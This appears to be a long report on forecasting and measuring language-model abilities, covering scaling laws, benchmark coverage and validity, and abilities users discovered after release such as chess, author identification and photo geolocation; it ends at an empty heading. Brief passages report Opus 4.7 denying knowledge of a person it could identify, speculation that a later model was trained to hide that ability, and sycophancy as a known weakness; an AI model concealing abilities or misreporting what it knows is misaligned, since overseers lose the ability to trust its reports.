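The largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. Models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing scored 2% or less without hints, but the hinted forecast based on them was within 3 points. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low. When several model families and two harder benchmarks were included, hinted forecasting cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case the standard law predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%, because it was fitted to two small models with scores near zero,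 which almost any curve would fit. The accuracy of the Delphi forecasts depended on training several copies of the small models. With only the original run at each size, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

Delphi's ability on GSM8K is emergent by Wei and colleagues' definition, since the small models barely have it. But researchers could forecast it once they had a better measurement, so whether an ability counts as unpredictable depends partly on the forecaster's methods. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related objection that defining emergence by sudden shifts in a graph ignores what happens inside the model.

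Commercial models are harder to forecast than a series like Delphi because their developers change many things besides scale. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after the initial text-prediction stage can make models that used similar amounts of computing perform very differently. Developers also rarely publish how much computing they used. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, therefore based their forecasts on release dates. They extrapolated the ratings models receive when people vote between pairs of answers, then converted these into benchmark scores. In tests on past models, the typical error was about 9.5 points.

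Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would be 54% in January 2026 with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best available one. The best score in December 2025 was around 81%. They had worried that their forecast was too low because it ignored the growing use of extra computing while a model works on an answer. Their two numbers are far apart because the result depends heavily on elicitation, which a forecaster also has to guess.

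Some forecasts for 2025 were too high and others too low. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that its scenario had put SWE-bench Verified at 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median prediction in a separate survey of forecasters was about right for the end of the year on two benchmarks, fairly close on two others, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of computer hacking. Epoch AI suspects that some respondents did not extrapolate the existing trend and that others expected companies to be reluctant to publish high scores.

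### A forecast needs a named task

Each of these forecasts began with a task someone had already chosen. To draw a curve, a forecaster needs questions, a scoring rule and results from earlier models. The hinting method also needs a worked solution to every question. Better methods can reduce the error in forecasts for a chosen task, but they can't identify new tasks to forecast. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that researchers probably don't know the full range of tasks that models can do from a prompt.

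A forecaster who tests the right task may still use the wrong prompt. In the results that Wei and colleagues collected, asking a model to reason step by step beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations or more. A forecaster who tried it on smaller models would have seen no benefit and could reasonably have left it out of the forecast.

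## Do benchmarks cover what people use models for, and do they measure what their names say?

The tasks that researchers choose for benchmarks and forecasts may not be the ones people use models for. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish statistics on what their users ask for, which we can compare with the benchmarks that developers advertise.

### What people ask for

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from personal ChatGPT accounts between July 2024 and September 2026. A language model sorts a sample of one million messages a month by topic (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). In September 2026, the largest topic was practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and health and fitness questions), with 28.1% of messages. Writing, which includes editing and translation, accounted for 21.4%. Requests for information made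 up about one message in five (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*). Programming, maths and data analysis together made up only 4.6%, down from 13.5% in July 2024.

These figures leave out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so they understate technical work, perhaps by a lot. The figures also change as the product changes. The share of messages about images and other media rose from 2.0% to 8.8% over the same period, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports steady growth since ChatGPT got a new image generator in April 2026. Someone designing a benchmark from the 2024 figures would have had little reason to test image generation.

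Claude's users do more technical work, but how much more depends on how it is counted. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations were the largest category at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. These figures exclude Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) instead matched conversations on its consumer website to the tasks of different occupations, and 35% matched tasks in computer and mathematical jobs. The samples differ somewhat, and so do the categories. If a programmer asks what an error message means, the conversation would count as computer work under the March method and as an explanation under the June method.

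### What developers advertise

For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers mentioned in their announcements of 139 model releases in 2025. AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, was the most popular and appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. It was followed by GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

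The researchers sorted the benchmarks by what their creators say they measure. The table shows these categories alongside the ChatGPT figures. The benchmark counts are approximate because they come from percentages in the paper. A benchmark can belong to more than one category.

| Topic | Share of ChatGPT messages, September 2026 | Related benchmarks among the 231 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practical guidance | 28.1% | Health 2, everyday common sense 7 |
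| Writing, editing and translation | 21.4% | Writing style 2, translation 5 |
| Seeking information | About 20% | Factual accuracy 11 |
| Images and other media | 8.8% | Making media 10, understanding media 46 |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 4.6% | Maths 51, coding 25 |

Another 45 or so benchmarks test general reasoning and knowledge, which could matter for any of these topics. Even so, the mismatch is large, since up to a third of the benchmarks test maths or coding and about 3% test writing style or translation. Baack and colleagues also count ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks as tests of maths. That count is slightly too high, because their own breakdown of GPQA Diamond, one of the ten, lists only chemistry, physics and biology.

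Maths and programming are attractive to test because the answers are easy to check. Competitions supply new maths problems every year, and software can check a program by running it. A tactful email to a landlord is harder to test because there is no answer key to check it against.

A count of benchmarks is only a rough measure of coverage. One good writing test might be more useful than fifty maths tests, and a missing writing test matters less if a model's other scores predict how well it writes. The count also leaves out tests that developers run but don't advertise. The number of messages people send for a use is a poor guide to its importance, because a coding agent may do a day's work in response to one message, and a rare but dangerous use may deserve more testing than a common harmless one. Baack and colleagues found no benchmark in the announcements that addressed bias or safety,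 but developers usually cover those topics in separate documents.

### Six common uses

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, looked for benchmarks that matched particular uses. They started with a study of more than 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, picked out the tasks that ChatGPT could halve the time for, and grouped these into six uses. They then checked the six uses against more than four million Claude prompts, which Anthropic had matched to occupational tasks. Each of the 100 most common tasks fitted at least one of the six uses.

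The percentages below are shares of the use of those 100 tasks. They add up to more than 100% because a task can involve several uses.

| Use | Example | Share | Widely used benchmark? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical assistance | Write faster code | 65.1% | Yes |
| Reviewing work | Check an email for tone and clarity | 58.9% | None found |
| Generation | Write an "About us" page for a bakery | 25.5% | Two, after a wider search |
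| Information retrieval | Find the current price of mangoes in Australia | 16.6% | Yes |
| Summarisation | Summarise an author's main arguments | 16.6% | Yes |
| Data structuring | Convert references from one citation style to another | 4.0% | None found |

Miller and Tang therefore found no general benchmark for the second most common use, reviewing work, which includes tasks such as commenting on a colleague's report. However, SWE-bench Verified, which they list, does test correcting errors in software, which they count as both reviewing work and technical assistance. The shares also reflect who used Claude in early 2025. Miller and Tang suspect that programmers are over-represented because they send many prompts during one job.

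But a "yes" in the table can overstate how well benchmarks cover a use. MRCR, one of the summarisation benchmarks, tests whether a model can find the right piece of information among similar ones hidden in a long artificial text. A model could do this perfectly and still write summaries that leave out the main point. Most of the coding benchmarks Miller and Tang examined use only Python.

Anthropic's records contained 35,014 different tasks, but the top 100 accounted for just over half of all prompts and the top 500 for just under 80%. A benchmark suite with one good test for each of those 500 tasks would therefore cover most of what people do with Claude. The remaining fifth of prompts is spread over more than 34,000 tasks.

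### Counting concepts instead of topics

Topic labels are broad, and people have to choose them. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) derive much finer labels from the model's internal activity. They use a sparse autoencoder, a smaller neural network that other researchers have already trained on that activity.

A language model represents each token of a text internally as a long list of numbers. The autoencoder rewrites that list as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Each entry ideally corresponds to one concept, and software labels it in words, such as "English Premier League football discussions". An entry's activation is how strongly it contributes at a given token.

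The method then measures how much of a benchmark each concept takes up:

1. Run every benchmark question through the model and the autoencoder.
2. For each question, average a concept's activation over all the tokens, so that long questions don't count for more than short ones.
3. Add up these averages over all the questions to get the concept's total for the benchmark.
4. Divide by the average total for all the concepts in the dictionary.

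If $\tilde{s}_{c,i}$ is the average activation of concept $c$ in question $i$, and the dictionary has $K$ concepts, the coverage of $c$ in benchmark $b$ is

$$\chi_{b,c} = \frac{\sum_i \tilde{s}_{c,i}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'}\sum_i \tilde{s}_{c',i}}$$

A coverage value of 1 means that the benchmark covers the concept as much as an average concept. For example, if a dictionary had only three concepts, with totals of 60, 29 and 1, the average total would be 30 and the coverages would be 2, 0.97 and 0.03. For a group of benchmarks, the researchers average a concept's coverage across them, weighting every benchmark equally, whatever its size. They call a concept missing if this average is almost zero.

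They applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, and ten benchmarks: two each on factual accuracy, maths, and ethics and bias, and four on reasoning. The benchmarks covered most concepts little and a few a great deal, including football and the start of a new conversation. Keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for role-play was among the least covered. The ten benchmarks missed 314 concepts completely, about 1% of the dictionary. Several of these were about law or the assistant's own situation and instructions. Coverage was similarly uneven with an autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

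Some concepts come up more often than others in any large body of text, so the unevenness doesn't by itself mean that anyone chose the benchmarks badly. Many concepts are also irrelevant to a particular test, as football is to a maths exam. The researchers had another language model judge relevance, and it rated between 4.9% and 34.5% of the Llama concepts as relevant, depending on the benchmark. The 314 missing concepts are best treated as a list for benchmark authors to check.

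The same activations can also break down a benchmark score. If $m_i$ is the mark for question $i$, the model's score on concept $c$ is

$$\frac{\sum_i m_i\,\tilde{s}_{c,i}}{\sum_i \tilde{s}_{c,i}}$$

so questions count for more when the concept is more active in them. This picked out weaknesses that researchers already knew about, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), as well as some new ones. Averages can hide a lot of variation. Bohacek and colleagues cite a study of MATH, a set of competition problems, in which a model scored 54% overall but between 27% and 74% on individual topics. A low score on a concept can have an innocent explanation, though, since the concept may simply turn up in hard questions.

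The method can only count concepts that the autoencoder has learned, as its inventors point out. An ability that matches none of those concepts can't appear on the list of missing concepts. The method also looks for concepts in the questions, and a question can mention a contract without testing any legal skill. It could miss an ability such as hiding a message in a limerick, which depends on what the model writes and on an unusual combination of familiar concepts.

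### Three kinds of validity

A benchmark on the right subject can still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists have worked on this problem for a long time because nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly and check a test against it. They use three terms that also apply to benchmarks:

- Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the thing the test is meant to measure.
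- Content validity is the degree to which the test's tasks represent all the important parts of that thing.
- Criterion validity is the degree to which scores agree with some other accepted measure of the same thing.

Content and criterion validity are both evidence for construct validity. The invented Contract Reasoning benchmark has poor content validity because it contains no long contracts. To check its criterion validity, a law firm could have lawyers grade several models' work on real contracts, without knowing which model produced it, and see whether the models with higher benchmark scores got higher grades.

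Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark authors address these issues. They used a keyword search to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences to 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened out clearly unsuitable papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine human experts read these, kept 445, and answered a list of questions about each.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) were contested, as is common with words like "harmlessness". 61.2% of the papers measured something with several parts. "Agentic" ability, for example, includes working out what the user wants and producing output in the right form. Readers can't tell from a single score which part a model failed at, so the reviewers recommend measuring each one separately.

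The benchmarks were weaker in their choice of tasks. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query for a real question, and 28.5% used only artificial ones. In 27.0%, at least some items were chosen because they were easy to obtain. In 21.1%, models had to answer in a structured format, which can be difficult in itself, so a model may lose marks for a misplaced bracket. The reviewers suggest testing formatting separately and allowing retries.

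Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers counted fairly weak evidence, such as an argument that the design captured users' intentions better. Fewer still (31.2%) compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, which is the closest thing in the review to a check of criterion validity. So for most academic benchmarks, the original paper doesn't show that a higher score goes with better results in practice, though the two may still be related.

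These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read the same 46 papers, and their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so whether a task counts as "real-world" is evidently also a matter of judgement.

### Names, labels and answer keys

The benchmarks that companies advertise have similar problems. Baack and colleagues examined five popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Humanity's Last Exam has a very general name, but 41% of its questions are on maths and only 9% are on the humanities and social sciences. Chemistry and physics make up 90% of GPQA Diamond. It was designed to provide difficult questions for experiments on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but developers routinely present the score as a measure of general reasoning.

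Developers also describe the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench's creators call it a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others listed it under reasoning or agents, and one developer, xAI, moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Someone who read only the labels would think the models had taken several different tests.

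Errors in a benchmark's answer key can cause correct answers to be marked wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It reported in July 2025 that published research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of them. If all of those official answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 71% on these questions. More than 60% of the mentions of the exam in the 2025 announcements came after the FutureHouse review. Miller and Tang cite a 57% error rate in the virology section of MMLU, the 57-subject exam.

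Errors in an answer key can hide a model's ability, as an unsuitable prompt can, but better prompting won't reveal it. To find the errors, someone has to read the questions on which strong models are marked wrong.

### The case that scores are too high

Most of the evidence so far concerns abilities that benchmarks miss, but Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, gives a three-part argument that benchmarks overstate models' abilities.

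Developers use benchmarks as targets as well as measurements. The questions may have been in a model's training data, and even when they weren't, developers choose designs and training data that raise the scores. Fodor compares this to coaching for an IQ test, which improves the score but makes it a worse predictor of how someone will do on other tasks. On SciEval, a science benchmark, GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of physics questions from public sources and 26% of newly generated ones. One explanation is that the public questions were in its training data, though the new questions may also have been harder.

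A test of intelligence that works for people may not work for models, because a machine may be able to do the task without intelligence, as chess programs showed long ago. Fodor cites interviews with 19 policy analysts, researchers and industry professionals who had used benchmarks to make decisions. Most doubted that the scores were very relevant to their own tasks.

Fodor's third and most important claim is that models often rely on superficial patterns, so their success doesn't carry over to slightly different problems. Several experiments support it:

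- In GSM-Symbolic, researchers changed the names and numbers in school maths problems, and accuracy fell by between 1 and 9 percentage points. Adding a relevant-looking but useless detail cut it by up to 65 points.
- GPT-4 was nearly 100% accurate on some versions of a test about other people's false beliefs, and got every item wrong on two of the five versions.
- BERT, a much smaller and older language model, learned to solve logic puzzles almost perfectly. When researchers generated puzzles of the same type with a different procedure, its accuracy dropped sharply, close to chance on the harder ones.

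The BERT result shows that a benchmark can fail to measure what its name says even when no answers have leaked. The procedure that generated the training puzzles accidentally introduced statistical regularities, and BERT used them. Test puzzles from the same procedure contained the same regularities, so a high score was not evidence of logical deduction.

Fodor's evidence suggests that newer models have improved somewhat on these weaknesses. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Adding useless details lowered its score by 17 points, compared with 65 for the worst-affected model. That is still a serious weakness on school maths. Fodor also says that models often fail on longer problems even when the individual steps are no harder, but Kazemi and colleagues found in 2025 that the model they tested stayed accurate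 on true-or-false expressions however long they made them.

The claim has held up least well in advanced mathematics. Fodor doubted that high scores on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems with numerical answers, would show real mathematical competence, because a model might guess an answer by some shortcut. Fodor also saw no strong reason to think that reasoning models had overcome the problem. Language models have since solved open problems in mathematics, which they can't have done just by recognising test questions, because there was no answer to memorise and a correctly guessed number would not count as a proof.

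The argument about measurement holds up much better than the prediction about models. A model that can prove new theorems may still have seen the questions in a particular benchmark, which would inflate its score. Only a test on new questions can measure by how much.

Fodor's examples are also consistent with models having undiscovered abilities, because they concern how reliably a model performs rather than how well it can perform at its best. A tester who chose one of the two versions of the false-belief test on which GPT-4 did badly would report no ability, while a tester who chose a version on which it did well would report near-perfect skill.

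### Correct answers and practical help

Even a valid test of a model's knowledge may be a poor guide to what a person can do with the model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

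In a written biology exam, such as the biology questions in GPQA Diamond, the model gets a complete question and its answer is marked. In a laboratory, the novice has to notice what has gone wrong, describe it to the model, judge whether the advice makes sense and carry it out by hand. The exam tests none of those steps, so the trial is a much closer measure of whether a model would help an untrained person do dangerous work.

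The result is limited evidence of safety. "No significant difference" means the trial could not distinguish any effect from chance, so a modest benefit is still possible. The result also applies only to models from mid-2025 and to novices. Experienced biologists would know better what to ask, and might get help that novices could not get from the same models.

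## What did users find in GPT-4 and later models that the release tests had not shown?

What people learn about a released model depends on what they think to ask it. Since 2023, users have found that language models can play chess, name the writer of an unsigned text and work out where a photograph was taken. They have also found failures that are surprising given the models' exam results.

### The exam results for GPT-4

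OpenAI's report on GPT-4, released with the model in March 2023, gives a lot of space to exams written for people. OpenAI followed the scoring rules of the real exams, including those for written answers, and estimated where GPT-4 would have ranked among human candidates. It also ran each exam without the questions that had appeared in the training data, and reported the lower of the two scores. The table shows 8 of the 34 results.

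| Exam | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform Bar Exam (for US lawyers) | 10th | 90th |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 40th | 88th |
| GRE Verbal (graduate admission) | 63rd | 99th |
| GRE Writing | 54th | 54th |
| AP Calculus BC (advanced school maths) | 0–7th | 43rd–59th |
| AP English Literature | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| AMC 10 (school maths competition) | 10th–19th | 6th–12th |
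| Codeforces (programming contests) | Below 5th | Below 5th |

A second table gives scores on seven benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, school science, reading, school maths and short Python programs. OpenAI left out BIG-bench, the broadest test available at the time, because parts of it had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data.

### What Microsoft's researchers tried

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft explored an early, text-only version of GPT-4 without a fixed test while OpenAI was still developing it. They published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* eight days after the release. OpenAI and Microsoft knew of the findings before the release, but the public learned of them only afterwards.

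Researchers asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams. The model had to choose shapes and coordinates without seeing the result, and it produced a crude but recognisable animal. Because it might have copied the code, the researchers removed the horn from an altered version and asked the model to put it back, and it attached the horn to the head. They also repeated the original request over about a month, and the drawings improved as OpenAI continued to train the model.

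Another task was to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that the pile was stable. GPT-4's answer was to lay the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square, rest the laptop on them, and finish with the bottle and the nail. This is sensible because it spreads the laptop's weight across the eggs. An exact-match benchmark could not easily include this puzzle, since several arrangements might work and someone has to judge them.

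Critics objected that outsiders could not reproduce the work. OpenAI never released the early version of GPT-4 that Bubeck and colleagues had used. Anyone could give the public version the same prompts, but the unicorns it drew could not confirm or refute the original results. OpenAI had also declined to describe how it built its training data, so outsiders could not check it for similar drawings or puzzles. Bubeck and colleagues themselves called their approach somewhat subjective and informal.

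The discoveries that ordinary users made later are easier to assess, because other people could try the same model.

### Chess

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If two players have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of the first, counting a draw as half a win, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

so a player rated 1800, who would be strong at most clubs, should score about 99% against one rated 1000.

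Twitter user GrantSlatton (2023) tried to build a chess program around GPT-4 and expected it to reach a rating of about 1000. Even with descriptions of the board and step-by-step reasoning, it lost badly to a program that looked only one move ahead. Then, in September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues a text instead of replying in a chat. OpenAI's documentation described its capabilities as similar to those of GPT-3-era models, so nobody had reason to expect it to play chess well.

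GrantSlatton had the new model continue a game record formatted like one between grandmasters, in Portable Game Notation (PGN), which lists the players, their ratings and the moves. The model beat the chess program Stockfish at a level of about 1700 and lost respectably at about 2000. Another user then ran an automated test of 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and also estimated the model's rating at around 1800. Of its 8,000 moves, 99.7% were legal.

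*Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) examined whether the model was remembering old games. The prompt named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, with ratings of 2900 and 2800, and then listed the moves so far. The model still played well in positions that had never occurred online, which rules out simple copying.

The model plays differently from an ordinary chess program, though. Carlini took chess puzzles from real games and gave the model the full record of moves leading up to each one. It solved at least one very hard puzzle and missed some trivial ones. Carlini then used software to find a bizarre but legal series of moves that led to the same position, so the best move was unchanged, but the model solved only half as many. The strange moves may have led it to imitate weak players, or it may have lost track of the pieces. Carlini could not tell which.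 When the opponent played a well-known joke opening by moving the king out on the second move, the model did the same. That is a terrible move, but it is a good prediction of what people play in such games.

Other users found another limit when the model played Fischer Random chess, where the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order. The model tried an illegal move on its second turn.

People have offered three explanations for why this model could play when GPT-4 apparently couldn't:

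- **Training games.** In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI researchers disclosed that GPT-4's training data included PGN records, and only from games between players rated 1800 or higher. This helps to explain how a language model could learn chess at all. It doesn't explain why GPT-4 did badly, since GPT-4 had those games.
- **Prompt format.** A chat splits a game into separate messages, unlike the records in the training data. In a later experiment, people who gave gpt-3.5-turbo extra training on chess got much better play when they presented the game as one block of text than when they split it into chat turns.
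- **Assistant training.** GrantSlatton suspected that training models to be chat assistants had damaged their chess. But gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had also had training to follow instructions, so such training can't always be fatal.

By November 2024, users had got the chat model GPT-4o to play chess almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. They gave it three examples of positions with legal moves and had it write out the whole game so far before each new move. The ability had evidently survived much of the assistant training, but ordinary chat prompts had not brought it out. Even earlier, a user had seen signs of it when ChatGPT, given the full game record at every turn, played legal moves at about 1000 Elo for 20 to 30 moves.

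GPT-4's chess ability probably surprised the public but not OpenAI. Someone at OpenAI had chosen chess games by the players' ratings, so the company had at least thought about chess. GrantSlatton's thread also mentions an earlier claim by Boris Power, an OpenAI employee, that GPT-4 played at a rating of about 1800. A chess test had been in OpenAI's public collection of tests for six months, though outsiders could contribute to that collection. None of this evidence shows that OpenAI had tried gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at chess before releasing it.

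### Who wrote this?

GPT-4's release report has no test of whether the model can identify the author of a text. A few people outside OpenAI had access to the base model, and some noticed that it could identify them. When the engineer Eric Drexler used it as a writing assistant, a character in the conversation it simulated kept insisting that the text was by Drexler. There may be no surviving record of that session, but another user ran a check that others could repeat. The user pasted in a comment from the LessWrong forum, added "comment by", and read the probabilities the model gave for the next word.

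After a comment by Gwern Branwen, the model gave Branwen's name a probability of about 92%. After a comment by another forum member, Beth Barnes, it gave her name only about 6%. But it had still picked up a lot of information about the author, since Barnes's name was about 1,100 times more probable after her comment than after someone else's in the same discussion. With davinci-002, a weaker base model, the ratio was only about 4. A test that marked only the top answer right or wrong would have missed this signal in both models.

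Branwen was easy to identify, with more than 11,000 comments on the forum, and the subject matter must have reduced the number of likely authors. The base model was also unnecessary. Another user gave the same comment to the public version of GPT-4, which named Branwen in all ten tries. Hardly anyone had thought to look for this ability, although it could have been found by anyone with access to GPT-4.

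The ability of models to identify a writer from a short passage became much better known in April 2026, when the journalist Kelsey Piper published *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* in The Argument. Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly attributed 125 words from an unpublished draft about a television comedy to Piper, while ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other writers. Claude also identified Piper from a school progress report, part of a fantasy novel (after about 500 words) and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. To rule out the possibility that the model was using account information, Piper used incognito mode, had a friend run the test on another computer, and queried the model through Anthropic's API.

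One reader first got wrong names, most of which came from a list of favourite writers in the reader's account settings. After deleting the list, the reader repeatedly got Piper's name. Another reader suggested that Claude guessed Piper because Piper was known for playing this guessing game with AI models. This would fit one of Piper's failed tests, in which Claude read a friend's messages from a group chat and guessed Piper and another member of the group. Piper attributes those wrong guesses to friends picking up each other's writing habits.

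Fame does not fully explain why models can guess who wrote a text, because much less famous people got similar results. *Claude knows who you are* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 reliably identified the blog's author, a self-described very minor internet personality, from a text, although in a separate chat it denied knowing anything about this person.

The best evidence comes from *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). The study gave models a single review written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference, and asked them to name its author, without web access or a list of candidates. It used 15,136 reviews by 3,342 researchers. The conference had published a list of its reviewers, but never the reviews or who wrote each one, so no model could have memorised the answers. To keep the reviews private, a team member who had helped run the conference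 carried out this part of the study alone.

Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55.5% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 48.8%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5.4%. These figures count answers with abbreviated first names or missing middle names as correct. When names had to match exactly, Fable 5.2 scored 50.2%. It also gave the correct username for 31% of new Reddit comments. That rate was 2% for people who had not posted in the same part of Reddit over the previous year and 69% for those with more than 500 posts.

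This pattern suggests that models can identify people whose writing was in their training data. In a separate question, Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to rate how familiar it was with each reviewer's name, on a scale from 0 to 3. It identified the reviewer in none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and in 76% of those by people it rated 3.

A model might also identify an author from the topic rather than the style. To test this, the team asked Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who work on the problem in each of 34 new papers on language processing. It named one of the paper's authors in 4 cases when given five keywords, and in 18 when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, it was right in 26. So topic explains a lot, but the full text adds something. In another test, the team had a model rewrite reviews to disguise their style while keeping the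 content. Two models' accuracy on a smaller set of private reviews fell from about 41% to 15%. Style evidently matters a great deal there, although the rewriting may also have removed some clues in the content.

The models' explanations are less reliable evidence. Piper thought many were nonsense, such as Claude's claim that a film was a famous favourite among effective altruists. Desai and colleagues checked 5,414 factual claims in the explanations for ICML reviews and found support for about 96%. But even when a fact about a reviewer is true, it may not be why the model picked that name.

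An ability can also seem to vanish from one version to the next. In *Claude doesn't know who you are*, the blogger who had repeated Piper's experiment reported that Opus 4.8 refused far more often than 4.7 and never guessed the right name. Readers disagreed about whether Anthropic had trained the model to hide the ability, the ability had weakened as a side effect of other changes, or Opus 4.8 was simply worse at several things. One reader got a correct answer from Opus 4.8 for one text, then got twenty wrong names for another after four rounds of persuasion.

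The later study shows how much a refusal can depend on the product, though it can't establish what happened to Opus 4.8. When the researchers queried Fable 5.2 through Claude Code, it gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with only 14 through the programming interface. A tester who used only Claude Code would have underestimated what the model could do through the programming interface.

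### Where is this?

OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o3, in April 2025, included image tests on college-level questions, maths with diagrams and scientific charts. It gave no score for working out where a photograph was taken. Users soon found that o3 was very good at this. The example that got the most attention came from the journalist Kelsey Piper, who gave the model a picture of a nearly featureless beach. It correctly named Marina State Beach in Monterey, California.

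Sceptics suspected that o3 had read location data in the image file, remembered earlier conversations or traced the user's internet address. Scott Alexander tried to exclude these possibilities in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. (GeoGuessr is a game in which players guess where street photographs were taken.) He copied each picture as a screenshot to strip out hidden data and flipped it left to right to make it harder to match with a known image. All but one of the main test pictures were old personal photographs that had never been online. He also used Piper's prompt, a very long list of instructions on what to look for and how to avoid hasty conclusions.

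| Photograph | o3's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Flat plain on the Texas–New Mexico border | Right region, about 110 miles off |
| Rocks and a home-made flag near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Correct to within a few miles |
| College dorm room in California | Wrong state, roughly right date |
| Close-up of a lawn in Michigan | Wrong |
| Brown water of the Mekong in Thailand | Wrong river, with the Mekong as fourth guess |
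| House in Michigan | Wrong, in Minnesota |

The last result looks odd because a house has more detail than a pile of rocks. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* gives a possible explanation, based on readers' own tests, that o3 does best at places tourists often photograph. That describes the Nepal trail and the California beach, but not an ordinary street in Michigan. o3's lead over people may also seem larger than it was. A GeoGuessr expert lost to it only narrowly in a separate contest without Piper's prompt, and a few others who tried the same pictures beat its score.

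*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test, which used 500 new photographs of streets, homes and people in California. It compared 13 models with 268 people who could search the internet but had little experience of the task. Counting only valid answers, the reasoning models located about 12% of the photographs to within 1,850 feet (564 metres) on the first guess. Leaving out the Claude models, which often gave no usable answer, this was about twice the volunteers' success rate. The team took the photographs itself, so the models couldn't have memorised them, though they may have seen other pictures of the same streets.

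Piper's prompt was also famous, and many users assumed it was responsible for the ability. A 2026 blog post, *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, compared the prompt with a short, plain one on 200 public photographs, and also tested two newer OpenAI models.

| Model and prompt | Median error | Within 25 km, out of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3, plain prompt | 83 km | 58 |
| o3, Piper's prompt | 102 km | 59 |
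| GPT-5.4, plain prompt | 163 km | 26 |
| GPT-5.5, plain prompt | 157 km | 39 |

The long prompt made no useful difference. Users had credited it for o3's success without trying a simple prompt on the same pictures. The newer models did clearly worse than o3, although they are stronger overall. Some of these photographs may have been in the training data, but that wouldn't explain why later models did worse. The test used only one prompt for each newer model, so it doesn't show whether they have lost the ability or need a different approach.

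Benchmarks for photo location did exist, but a system could score well on them partly by recognising who took a photograph. Many specialised systems compare a photograph with a reference collection of pictures from known places. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that such systems prefer pictures by the same photographer, even over equally similar pictures that other people took the same distance away. When the researchers removed each photographer's other pictures from the collections for two benchmarks, the previous leaders fell to third and fourth, and two general-purpose models with no special training for the task rose to first and second. Anyone relying on the usual rankings would have underestimated the general-purpose models.

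heise online's *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely* reports that OpenAI confirmed that o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini can work out where a photograph was taken. OpenAI had already tested its 2023 image model, GPT-4V, on naming the city in a photograph, because of the privacy risk. It presumably knew that o3 might do this well, but buyers would not have known from the launch scores.

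### Failures that users found

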